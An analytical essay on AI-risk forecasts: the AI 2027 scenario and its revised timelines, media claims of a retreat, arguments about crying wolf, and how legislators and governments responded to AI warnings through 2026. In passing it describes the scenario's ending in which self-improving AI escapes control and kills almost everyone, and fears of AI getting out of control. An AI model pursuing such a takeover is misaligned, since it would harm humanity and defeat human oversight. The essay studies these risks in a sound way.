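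How the critic found the example also matters. A past warning chosen at random that turned out false would be slight evidence about warnings in general, but the listener learns almost nothing from one the critic picked because it was false. Alexander admitted that his own side does the same thing. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could release it. That story shows only that experts can be wrong about what is impossible. Alexander added that even the coffee example is a poor one, because coffeehouses did breed revolution, as kings had feared.

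Nobody would be left to record a correct warning of extinction. Suppose people on each of 1,000 planets hear ten such warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right. About 349 planets survive all ten, and people there can truthfully say that every warning so far has been wrong.

A perfect record of failed warnings is still some evidence, though weak, that the risk was low. Suppose there are another 1,000 planets where each warning has only a 1% chance of being right. About 904 of these survive. Someone who knows only that their planet has survived should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it is one of the safer ones from 50% to about 72%, although philosophers disagree about whether survivors may reason this way. The excuse also doesn't apply to Ehrlich, because billions of people would have survived the famines he predicted and could have confirmed that he was right.

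Past failed forecasts are a stronger argument against AI forecasts when the critic identifies a mistake that both share. Von Foerster and Ehrlich both projected a trend forward and underestimated how people would respond to it, by having fewer children or growing more food. AI forecasters project trends too, and could also underestimate how companies and governments will respond. But the critic has to show that those responses will be enough to prevent catastrophe, not just cite past false alarms.

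One AI safety advocate replied to Guo by looking into the earlier scares. Doctors had worried that train journeys caused madness, and New Yorkers had worried about electrocution, but the advocate found no credible claim that trains or electricity would end the world. Some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists agreed that it was safe, whereas many leading AI researchers share the fear of AI. This is a real difference, but alarmed experts can also be wrong. Prominent scientists supported Ehrlich's forecast of mass death, which the advocate did not discuss.

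Critics also accuse AI risk advocates of raising false alarms about AI itself. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at the same conference that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing new systems that did not end the world. The advocate asked on social media for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and received none that qualified. This was a weak test, because most people who saw the request were probably sympathetic. But several of the examples offered were proposals to regulate AI above a certain level of computing power, and a call for precautions is not a prediction that disaster will follow without them. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton gave a range of 5 to 20 years for AI smarter than humans, so nobody can say he was wrong until 2043.

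Audiences may not be so careful about the definition. In the discussion that followed, one reader objected to judging advocates only by whether their statements were strictly false, since people also notice what a frightening post leaves out. The advocate accepted that some groups had exaggerated, and wrote that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared by about 2035.

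## The record of AI 2027 and its revisions

Forecasters can lose trust by changing a predicted date before it has passed. *AI 2027* is the best case for studying this because its authors have published their revisions and the reasons for them. In the nine months after the scenario appeared, their dates moved later, and newspapers reported a retreat. Over the next ten months the dates moved earlier, ending roughly where they had started.

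### What the scenario claimed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) predicted that over the next decade superhuman AI would change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did. It illustrated this with a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are unreliable in mid-2025, take over its coding in early 2027, and improve themselves into superintelligence by the end of that year. In one ending, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control; in the other, it races ahead and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

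In the AI 2027 scenario, the year in the title is when AI reaches a capability milestone, and the harm comes three years later. Inc magazine nonetheless ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027".

The authors did not think 2027 was more likely than not, even as the year the capabilities would arrive. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, subtitled his Astral Codex Ten announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, but they kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

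Readers had good reason to take the title as a prediction. The front page called the scenario the authors' "best guess" and said "our goal is predictive accuracy". It also described the story as one of many possible futures, but mentioned only in a footnote that the authors' medians were later than 2027. The authors didn't add a front-page note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians were later, until November 2025. They had also invited people to judge the forecast by writing that concrete predictions would let people evaluate years later who was right.

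### Eight updates and five milestones

The group's later forecasts are easy to misread because they concern different milestones:

- An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman coder is somewhat stronger. It does the work of 30 copies of every engineer at the company, each as good as the best one and working 30 times as fast.
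- A superhuman AI researcher makes the company's human researchers unnecessary too.
- Expert-level AI, which the group calls top-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group usually means by AGI.
- Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks.

| Date | What the forecast concerns | Forecast |
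|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Expert-level AI | Median of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland) |
| November 2025 | Expert-level AI | "Around 2030" (Kokotajlo) |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | About 3 to 5 years later than in the April 2025 model |
| January 2026 | Expert-level AI | Median of December 2030 (Kokotajlo) and January 2035 (Lifland) |
| February 2026 | Speed of progress in 2025 | About 65% of the scenario's pace |
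| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid 2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |
| November 2026 | Expert-level AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Only rows about the same milestone are comparable. Much of the gap between Kokotajlo's "around 2030" and his mid-2028 median for an automated coder exists because coding is easier to automate than everything else, not because he suddenly changed his mind. The December row comes from a model run with Lifland's settings, and he thought the true date was probably later than the model's.

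In August 2026 the group also decided that its forecast dates would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the authors had not agreed on whether to allow for governments or companies slowing it down. Under that assumption, a treaty that delayed AI until 2035 would not make the forecast for 2027 wrong, though critics would probably call that an excuse.

The changes since 2025 are small compared with earlier ones that drew no headlines. According to a history AI Futures Project published in January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about 2070 in 2018. It moved to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

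### Why the dates moved

The December 2025 delay came mostly from corrections to the group's own reasoning. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model published with the scenario. Under central settings, the superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 in the old model and in December 2031 in the new one. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, the computing power needed for experiments added about another, and other revised estimates added one more.

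The old model left out how research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and it also contained a bug. Outsiders had already found other problems. In May 2025 Lifland lengthened his timelines in response to feedback, according to a note in Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), *Timelines Forecast*. Lifland and Kokotajlo later paid a pseudonymous critic $500 for pointing out further mistakes, though they denied that these undermined their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

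In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first year with actual events. They had expected the best AI to solve 85% of a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, up from 72%, but it solved only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. Overall, they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In the scenario, OpenBrain's takeoff begins 21 months after AI 2027 was published. At 65% of that speed, it would begin after about 32 months, in late 2027.

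Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own AI 2027 forecasts at 65%, an average over categories, though averaging over individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75%. A critic still thought 65% was too generous because it relied heavily on measures such as benchmark scores and data centers. By Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate, the speedup that AI gives to AI research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17% of what they had predicted. In July, they raised the overall figure to about 75% as more data came in.

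The forecast dates began to move closer in April, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI was getting better at coding faster than the group had expected. The update relied mainly on measurements by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems to estimate the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Kokotajlo revised his estimate of how quickly this length doubles from every 5.5 months to every 4.

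He also reduced the task length an automated coder would need to handle from about three years to about one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone would bring the milestone about six months closer. The change was a judgment about how much capability is enough, and a skeptic could fairly give it less weight than the measurements.

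In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added methods based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, but they felt more confident in them.

The largest change came on November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of this below 4%.

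In December 2025, the group lengthened its timelines mainly because it expected less help from AI in AI research. If METR's estimate is right, that was a mistake, because by November 2026 AI was helping more than the original scenario had described. Lifland had also added more than a year to the new model's date for an automated coder because a similar adjustment had worked well for him before, but this time it probably made his forecast less accurate.

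Lifland and colleagues published the November update quickly because they thought it was urgent, and they warned that it might contain errors. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. But they subtitled the post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", so readers would again see a single year first.

### Reports of a retreat

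The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the December model as a postponement, with AI probably coding autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027 and superintelligence forecast for 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the authors as "backpedaling" and invited readers to "reel in the panic".

The authors had moved their dates later, but news reports exaggerated the delay. A reader who compared the year in the title with 2034 would have seen a delay of seven years, while Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI had moved by about two and a half. Several newspapers confused most likely years with medians and attributed the default forecast on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's more conservative settings. The group wrote to the publications it thought had made mistakes. Only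 one replied, and it denied any error.

News organizations also reported when forecasts moved earlier. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published in November 2026 by the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. People who read only the January and November headlines could reasonably conclude that AI forecasters have no idea when it will arrive.

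Officials still listened to Kokotajlo after the revisions. AI Futures Project lists his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management on September 30, 2026, eight months after the reports of a retreat. This is weak evidence that he kept his credibility, because warnings from Anthropic's researchers that month had made senators eager to hear from someone.

### David Sacks and the "Doomer narratives"

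Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that in August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". In the full post, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued that these narratives had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading AI would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. Instead, he wrote, the best models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another. His argument did not rest on any missed date.

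This was a fair point against one detail of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its competitors. In December of that year, Kokotajlo himself wrote that he did not expect any company to have such a lead. But the scenario's takeoff was not due until 2027, so Sacks had declared it wrong more than a year early. He also acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic" and could change.

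By November 2025, Sacks was attacking the motives of people who warned about AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his claim that a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" was turning the public against the technology. Publishing a better forecast doesn't answer that charge.

Sacks did not change his mind as evidence for faster progress grew. In September 2026 he suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown, telling CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). According to a Chinese translation posted by 历史的进城 (*萨克斯称Anthropic控制AI节奏呼吁实为RSI不在场证明*, 2026), he said in late October that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI, and that its call to pace AI development was an alibi prepared in case such AI got out of control.

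Sacks had thus begun to treat self-improving AI as something a company was actually building, but he didn't take back what he had said in 2025 in either statement. Both statements came before the November update, so they don't show how he reacted to it. They suggest that forecasters shouldn't count on their critics to apologize if events start to match the forecasts.

### What other forecasters and skeptics made of the November update

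Some close followers of AI thought the group had overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complained that many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He wrote of the forecasters' earlier mistakes that "past predictive failures are not what is important", and said people should prepare both for superintelligence in 2027 and for the possibility that it doesn't arrive.

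Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, describes first endorsing METR's findings and then growing less comfortable with them. His main objection was that the findings only concern how quickly AI is automating AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI research may be automated soon, but doubt that an automated AI researcher would quickly become expert at everything else, because data from other fields may be hard to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on whether AI would make that jump to other fields.

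Tadepalli knew the forecast well and quoted it correctly, but then summarized it as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". The group had given a 35–65% chance of AI that matches top experts, which it distinguishes from superintelligence. If a specialist simplifies the forecast this much, most newspaper readers will probably remember even less of it.

The same month, the philosopher Dan Williams, a skeptic, gave a more favorable judgment in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). He separated claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there. He wrote that it would be wrong to dismiss as charlatans the people who expect superintelligence soon, partly because some of them have impressive forecasting records. Kokotajlo, for example, anticipated chip export controls and AI that reasons step by step in a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks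 Like", more than a year before ChatGPT. A good record can therefore protect a forecaster's reputation when a later date turns out wrong, at least among people who know of the record.

### The dispute over the title

Some of the sharpest criticism of *AI 2027* came from people who share its authors' fears. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, said he shook his head at the title because he thought the authors were "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for a short-term gain, at the expense of others who had been more restrained. He had long told people to stop trading timelines as if they were astrological signs. But he did not complain about the title when the scenario came out, because he did not expect it to have any effect.

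Kokotajlo replied that the authors had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before the launch. They had held a survey to choose it. Kokotajlo's own first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", named after his successful 2021 post, and another candidate was "Crunchtime 2027". In hindsight, he thought that only "What Superintelligence Looks Like", among his top three, would have been better. Yudkowsky conceded that keeping quiet might have been a mistake.

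Others in the discussion defended the title. One thought no alternative would have attracted as much attention, and that the benefit would outweigh the harm even if AI took longer. Another argued that people who believe the danger is that close should say so loudly, partly so that everyone can see if they are wrong. A third doubted that the year mattered much, arguing that nobody would hold the title against its authors if AI had advanced dramatically by the end of 2027, and that calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have spared them criticism if it hadn't.

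The third argument overlooks the cases in between. Suppose AI does most of the coding by the end of 2027, but people still run the companies and nobody has lost control of anything. Supporters would say the scenario was a year or two early, and opponents would say 2027 had passed without the predicted takeoff.

One participant pointed out that Yudkowsky had himself implied dates. He had bet the economist Bryan Caplan that the world would end by 2030, and had suggested on social media that young children might not live to see kindergarten. The participant thought there was close to a 50% chance that AI capable of destroying humanity would not arrive until after 2037. If so, the participant thought, Yudkowsky would look worse than forecasters who had stated their probabilities. Listeners can infer a date even from a speaker who refuses to give one, and they may think the speaker is more certain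 than he is.

### Relaxing in 2028

In a separate LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested that if 2028 arrives and life seems much the same, people frightened by the most widely shared forecasts, such as *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, should relax and reconsider whom they listen to. Another replied that the people who spread such forecasts should also reconsider their methods, and asked whether the date in *AI 2027* was an honest forecast or was chosen to be close enough to scare people. Choosing a date for that purpose would risk exhausting the audience and crying wolf.

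Kokotajlo answered, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short." His record supports this answer, since he had given 2027 as his median from late 2022, well before the scenario needed a title, until early 2025. But by publication he had moved his median to the end of 2028, a year later than the title suggested, so a reader could accept that he was sincere and still find the title misleading.

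The test is vague because people disagree about what "much the same" means. One participant, whose median was between 2030 and 2032, expected to think in 2028 that only a few years were left, unless something had clearly blocked further progress. The participant who had questioned the authors' motives replied that most people treat a 10% risk as if it definitely will or definitely won't happen, so an uneventful 2027 would lead them to forget the scenario or use it to dismiss every other warning.

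The November update has made the test harder to pass. If expert-level AI doesn't arrive before 2028, a listener's trust in the group would fall from 50% to about 40% if the group had given a 35% chance of it arriving by then, and to about 26% if it had given 65%, under the same assumptions as in the earlier examples of missed dates. By January 2026 the authors had publicly moved to later dates, so they could have let the title's year pass without much notice. Instead they returned to 2027, which is hard to explain if they care mainly about their reputation.

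Participants also disagreed about why near dates get so much attention. One thought the emphasis made sense, because a government has to act now only if AI is coming soon, but expected the public to conclude that everyone had confidently predicted short timelines. Another objected that near dates spread because they are exciting, regardless of how much attention they deserve. Elsewhere, a writer with longer timelines wished that someone prominent would say publicly that AI could kill everyone but probably won't arrive soon, so that somebody would still have credibility if the early dates proved wrong.

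### Do people trust forecasters who revise?

Researchers have studied reactions to revised forecasts mainly in weather and public health. The psychologists Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn gave people two successive snowfall forecasts and asked them to decide whether to close schools. In their first experiment, published in 2020, people trusted the forecasts less if the second differed from the first, but inaccurate forecasts reduced trust more. Unexpectedly, changing the forecast increased trust in a follow-up three years later, perhaps because it alerted people to the uncertainty. Neither result gives forecasters a good reason to keep a date they no longer believe.

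How certain the original forecast sounded may matter more. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. They found that playing down the uncertainty of scientific projections could increase support for policies based on them, but that a later reversal could cancel the gain or reduce trust in science. *AI 2027* may have had a similar problem. It documented its uncertainty at length, but people who knew only the title had never seen this, so any later date looked like a reversal to them.

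Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen found that people who learn that experts have raised or lowered a probability expect the next change to go the same way. Someone who read in January 2026 that the forecasters had moved their date for superintelligence back might therefore have expected further delays and stopped worrying. But if a forecaster's reasoning is sound, the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable, because the forecast should already account for any change the forecaster could foresee.

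One exception applies to nearly every AI timeline. A median moves later if time passes and the AI does not arrive, even if the forecaster has learned nothing else. The invented forecaster in the first section had a median of 2031. If the AI has not arrived by the end of 2028, rescaling the same probabilities to leave out the years that have passed gives a median of 2033. A newspaper could report that as a two-year retreat, although the forecaster had said from the start that there was an 83% chance the AI would not arrive by the end of 2028.

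These findings may not fully apply to AI. People find out within a day or two whether a snow forecast was right, but they may see an AI forecast change many times before they can check it. Until then, a suspicious listener may think that a forecaster who keeps moving the date is trying to avoid ever being wrong.

Kokotajlo's record doesn't closely match that of a forecaster who keeps postponing his date. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that humanity would pass the point of no return by 2030, and six years later his dates are, if anything, earlier. He did postpone his dates in 2025, which is a sign of sincerity because he was then famous for a scenario named after an early date and had an obvious interest in defending it. His later return toward 2027 is weaker evidence of sincerity, because it supports the pause in AI development that he and his coauthors want.

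## When urgent warnings move policymakers

In most experiments on AI warnings, people read a message and then answered questions about it. Even when a warning convinces legislators, it may change nothing, because they still have to find time for it, defend it to voters, and agree on a law with colleagues who may not share their fear.

Officials have faced two large waves of alarm about AI, one in 2023 and one that began in September 2026. Unlike the main warnings of 2023, those of 2026 included a year for a catastrophe. If near dates move governments to act, the second wave should have achieved more than the first.

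### An audience with little time

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that British members of Parliament typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly deal with constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez, who briefs parliamentarians for ControlAI, found that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was useful only for mediocre chicken recipes.

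Local officials in the United States seem to be in a similar position. When Sophia Hatz, Baobao Zhang and others surveyed them in 2022 and 2023, many felt unprepared to make decisions about AI, but a majority favored government oversight. Republican support grew between the two surveys, after the release of ChatGPT made AI far more visible.

Elections give officials another reason to put off distant problems. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. A law to prevent an AI catastrophe has the same political weakness, since it imposes costs now and nobody sees the disaster it prevents. Predicting a near date can place the disaster within an official's term, but it doesn't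 make successful prevention easier to see.

Serving politicians may also be more attached to existing policy than other people are. Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. The politicians were more likely to stick with a policy when the task described it as the status quo.

Officials do respond to information when it comes with an action they can take. In Brazil, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns were ten percentage points more likely than other towns to adopt the letters. But a mayor can send letters cheaply and without a vote, whereas binding rules for AI companies need a majority, and the companies have lobbyists to oppose them.

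### Kingdon's policy windows

The best-known account of how these obstacles give way comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington. Kingdon described three streams that mostly develop separately:

- In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a crisis or a change in the statistics.
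- In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes for many years before anyone in power wants one.
- In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood change what leaders are willing to do.

When Kingdon's three streams of problems, policies and politics come together, a policy window opens, and a measure that had no chance a year earlier can pass. Some windows are predictable, such as the start of a new government, while others follow a disaster. Windows close when attention shifts, when the people in office change, or when officials think they have dealt with the problem. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem arises.

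A warning that names a date mainly affects the problem stream. It can persuade officials that AI is urgent, but it doesn't give them a bill or the votes to pass one. If no proposal is ready, the alarm may fade while specialists are still arguing over one.

Solender (2026) points out in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two parties now cooperate mostly after crises. His examples are the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The infrastructure law also fits Kingdon's account of the policy stream, because both parties had been promising such spending for years.

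Kingdon's theory is better at explaining events than at predicting them. If a law passes, an observer can say that a policy window was open. If none passes, the observer can say that there was no window or that advocates missed it. The theory is still useful for asking what was missing when a warning did not change policy.

### Briefing British parliamentarians

ControlAI's campaign in Britain provides the most detailed record of how legislators respond to warnings that AI could cause human extinction. ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign a statement that cites experts' concern about this risk, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation. The statement doesn't give a date for these threats.

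García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes a campaign to get lawmakers to sign a statement on AI risk. Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because signing seemed risky when no colleague had done it. Numbers then grew steadily until about 40 or 50 had signed. After that, supporters introduced García Martínez to colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. By February 2026, more than 100 had signed.

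García Martínez also relied on other people's authority. When she simply said that AI might cause extinction, legislators asked her to prove it. She had more success showing them the 2023 statement on extinction and its list of signatories, which some scanned for names they knew. When legislators suggested that company heads were hyping their product, she mentioned scientists with no such motive and employees who had risked losing millions of dollars to speak out.

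One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then she has raised practical steps earlier in the conversation. Others doubted that anything would work. One argued that society had failed even to remove videos of suicides from the internet, so it could hardly manage something as powerful as AI. Legislators, too, seem to need evidence that the recommended response would work.

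Support came more easily as the campaign went on. In May 2025, about one in three of the legislators García Martínez met had signed. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* puts the rate a year later at 48.5%. By then, 125 legislators had signed, and there had been more than 160 meetings. At a rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so dozens of legislators probably signed without needing a briefing. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which directly produced an estimated five to ten signatures. The emails may have helped indirectly by showing MPs that constituents cared.

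The post by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others and ranks it at or near the top for speed. The writers belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and disclose this conflict of interest. Their own figures show that ControlAI gained MPs' support more slowly than the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union. About half of ControlAI's 93 signatories at Westminster were members of the House of Commons, so it won around 46 MPs in 16 months, while the People's Pledge won 87 in about a year. But the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, early support from Boris Johnson and a cause that most voters already favored, whereas few people in Parliament had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began.

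García Martínez also credits sexualized deepfakes, which had made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate, and visible progress in AI, which had made the subject feel immediate. She met only parliamentarians who agreed to see her. Still, the campaign shows that legislators will publicly endorse an alarming claim with no date.

Turning signatures into law has been much harder. In March 2026, 11 MPs co-sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered it by early May. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, also introduced a bill written by ControlAI to prevent the development of superintelligence. Bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

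Ministers control most parliamentary time, and they mostly hear from the AI industry. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. A campaign can therefore win over many backbenchers without influencing the people who decide which bills get a vote.

### The warnings of 2023

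In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading company paused. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, signed by people including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neither document included an estimate of when a catastrophe might happen.

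Governments responded quickly with measures that needed no new law. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, under a 1950 defense law. Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park and set up an institute to test models. These measures were easier to adopt than a law and easier to undo. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

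Congress held hearings, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organized nine private forums with company heads, researchers and critics. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), more than 60 senators took part, and the forums produced a framework but no law. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked senators for regulation that May, but his request did not produce a law either.

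The main laws that followed came from places where legislators already had a proposal or kept returning to one. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so when alarm about ChatGPT spread, negotiators could add rules for general-purpose models to an advanced bill. They reached agreement in December 2023. In California, the governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024, but its sponsor, Scott Wiener, returned with a narrower one that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor signed it in September 2025, more than two years after the pause letter. If the letter helped bring about this law, advocates could not have seen that effect within six months.

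### Coxon's resignation and the Senate bill

Jacob Coxon left the AI industry when he resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, replied that Coxon was right. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger was describing the state of work he was responsible for, and that his admission was neither a leak nor an attack by a disgruntled former employee.

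Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International. Officials reacted almost at once, but the main effort in Congress stalled within three weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 8 | Coxon announces his resignation |
| September 9 | Hubinger agrees, and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% |
| September 10 | Senators from both parties may introduce a safety bill as early as the next week |
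| September 14 | AI stocks fall after company heads call for slower development; Trump calls the idea that AI will destroy humanity a hoax |
| September 16 | Reporters describe the window for action before the elections as essentially shut |
| September 29 | The Senate talks are at a standstill; companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump |
| November 3 | Democrats win control of the next Congress |
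| November 23 | Guterres asks for a global framework within a year |
| November 30 | Burnham calls on nations to agree that humans must always control AI |

The Senate bill was already in progress when Coxon resigned, so in Kingdon's terms the policy stream was moving before the alarm began. Two days after the resignation, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the bill was nearly ready, and senators rarely draft a complicated bill in two days. The title of her next article, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), also implies that the negotiators had disagreed before.

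The draft would have required AI companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). It would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The plan to override state laws divided people who agreed about the danger. On September 16, the groups that wrote to the Senate with ARI urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The Republican negotiator, Ted Cruz, had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

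The News International reported on September 12 that Cruz was now co-sponsoring the bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. If so, the agreement had broken down by September 29, when Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". It was unclear whether senators would even introduce it before the elections.

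Other members acted as the policy entrepreneurs Kingdon described, using the alarm to revive bills they already had. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier to create a federal program for evaluating advanced AI. In the House, Ted Lieu promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch" that would let a person shut down an AI system, and Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte promoted a broader bill.

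All of them were short of time. Coxon's warning left perhaps four years to act, but Congress had only about a week before the House left for six weeks, until after Election Day. Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before leaving, and most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. John Kennedy, a Republican senator with his own kill-switch bill, thought a broader AI law would be impossible before the elections and probably also in the weeks after them, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but expected no quick result.

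### The accord and the deadlines that followed

The White House could act without Congress. On September 29, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an accord in which AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by the end of January 2027.

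The accord resembles the voluntary commitments of 2023. Those came 52 days after the extinction statement, which gave no timeline, while the accord came 21 days after Coxon's warning, which gave one. The accord came faster and included outside audits, but these differences may have little to do with Coxon's timeline. Companies had already been making voluntary agreements about transparency, as ARI acknowledged in the September 16 letter, and they had just been through a summer of alarming incidents. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response to the September warnings.

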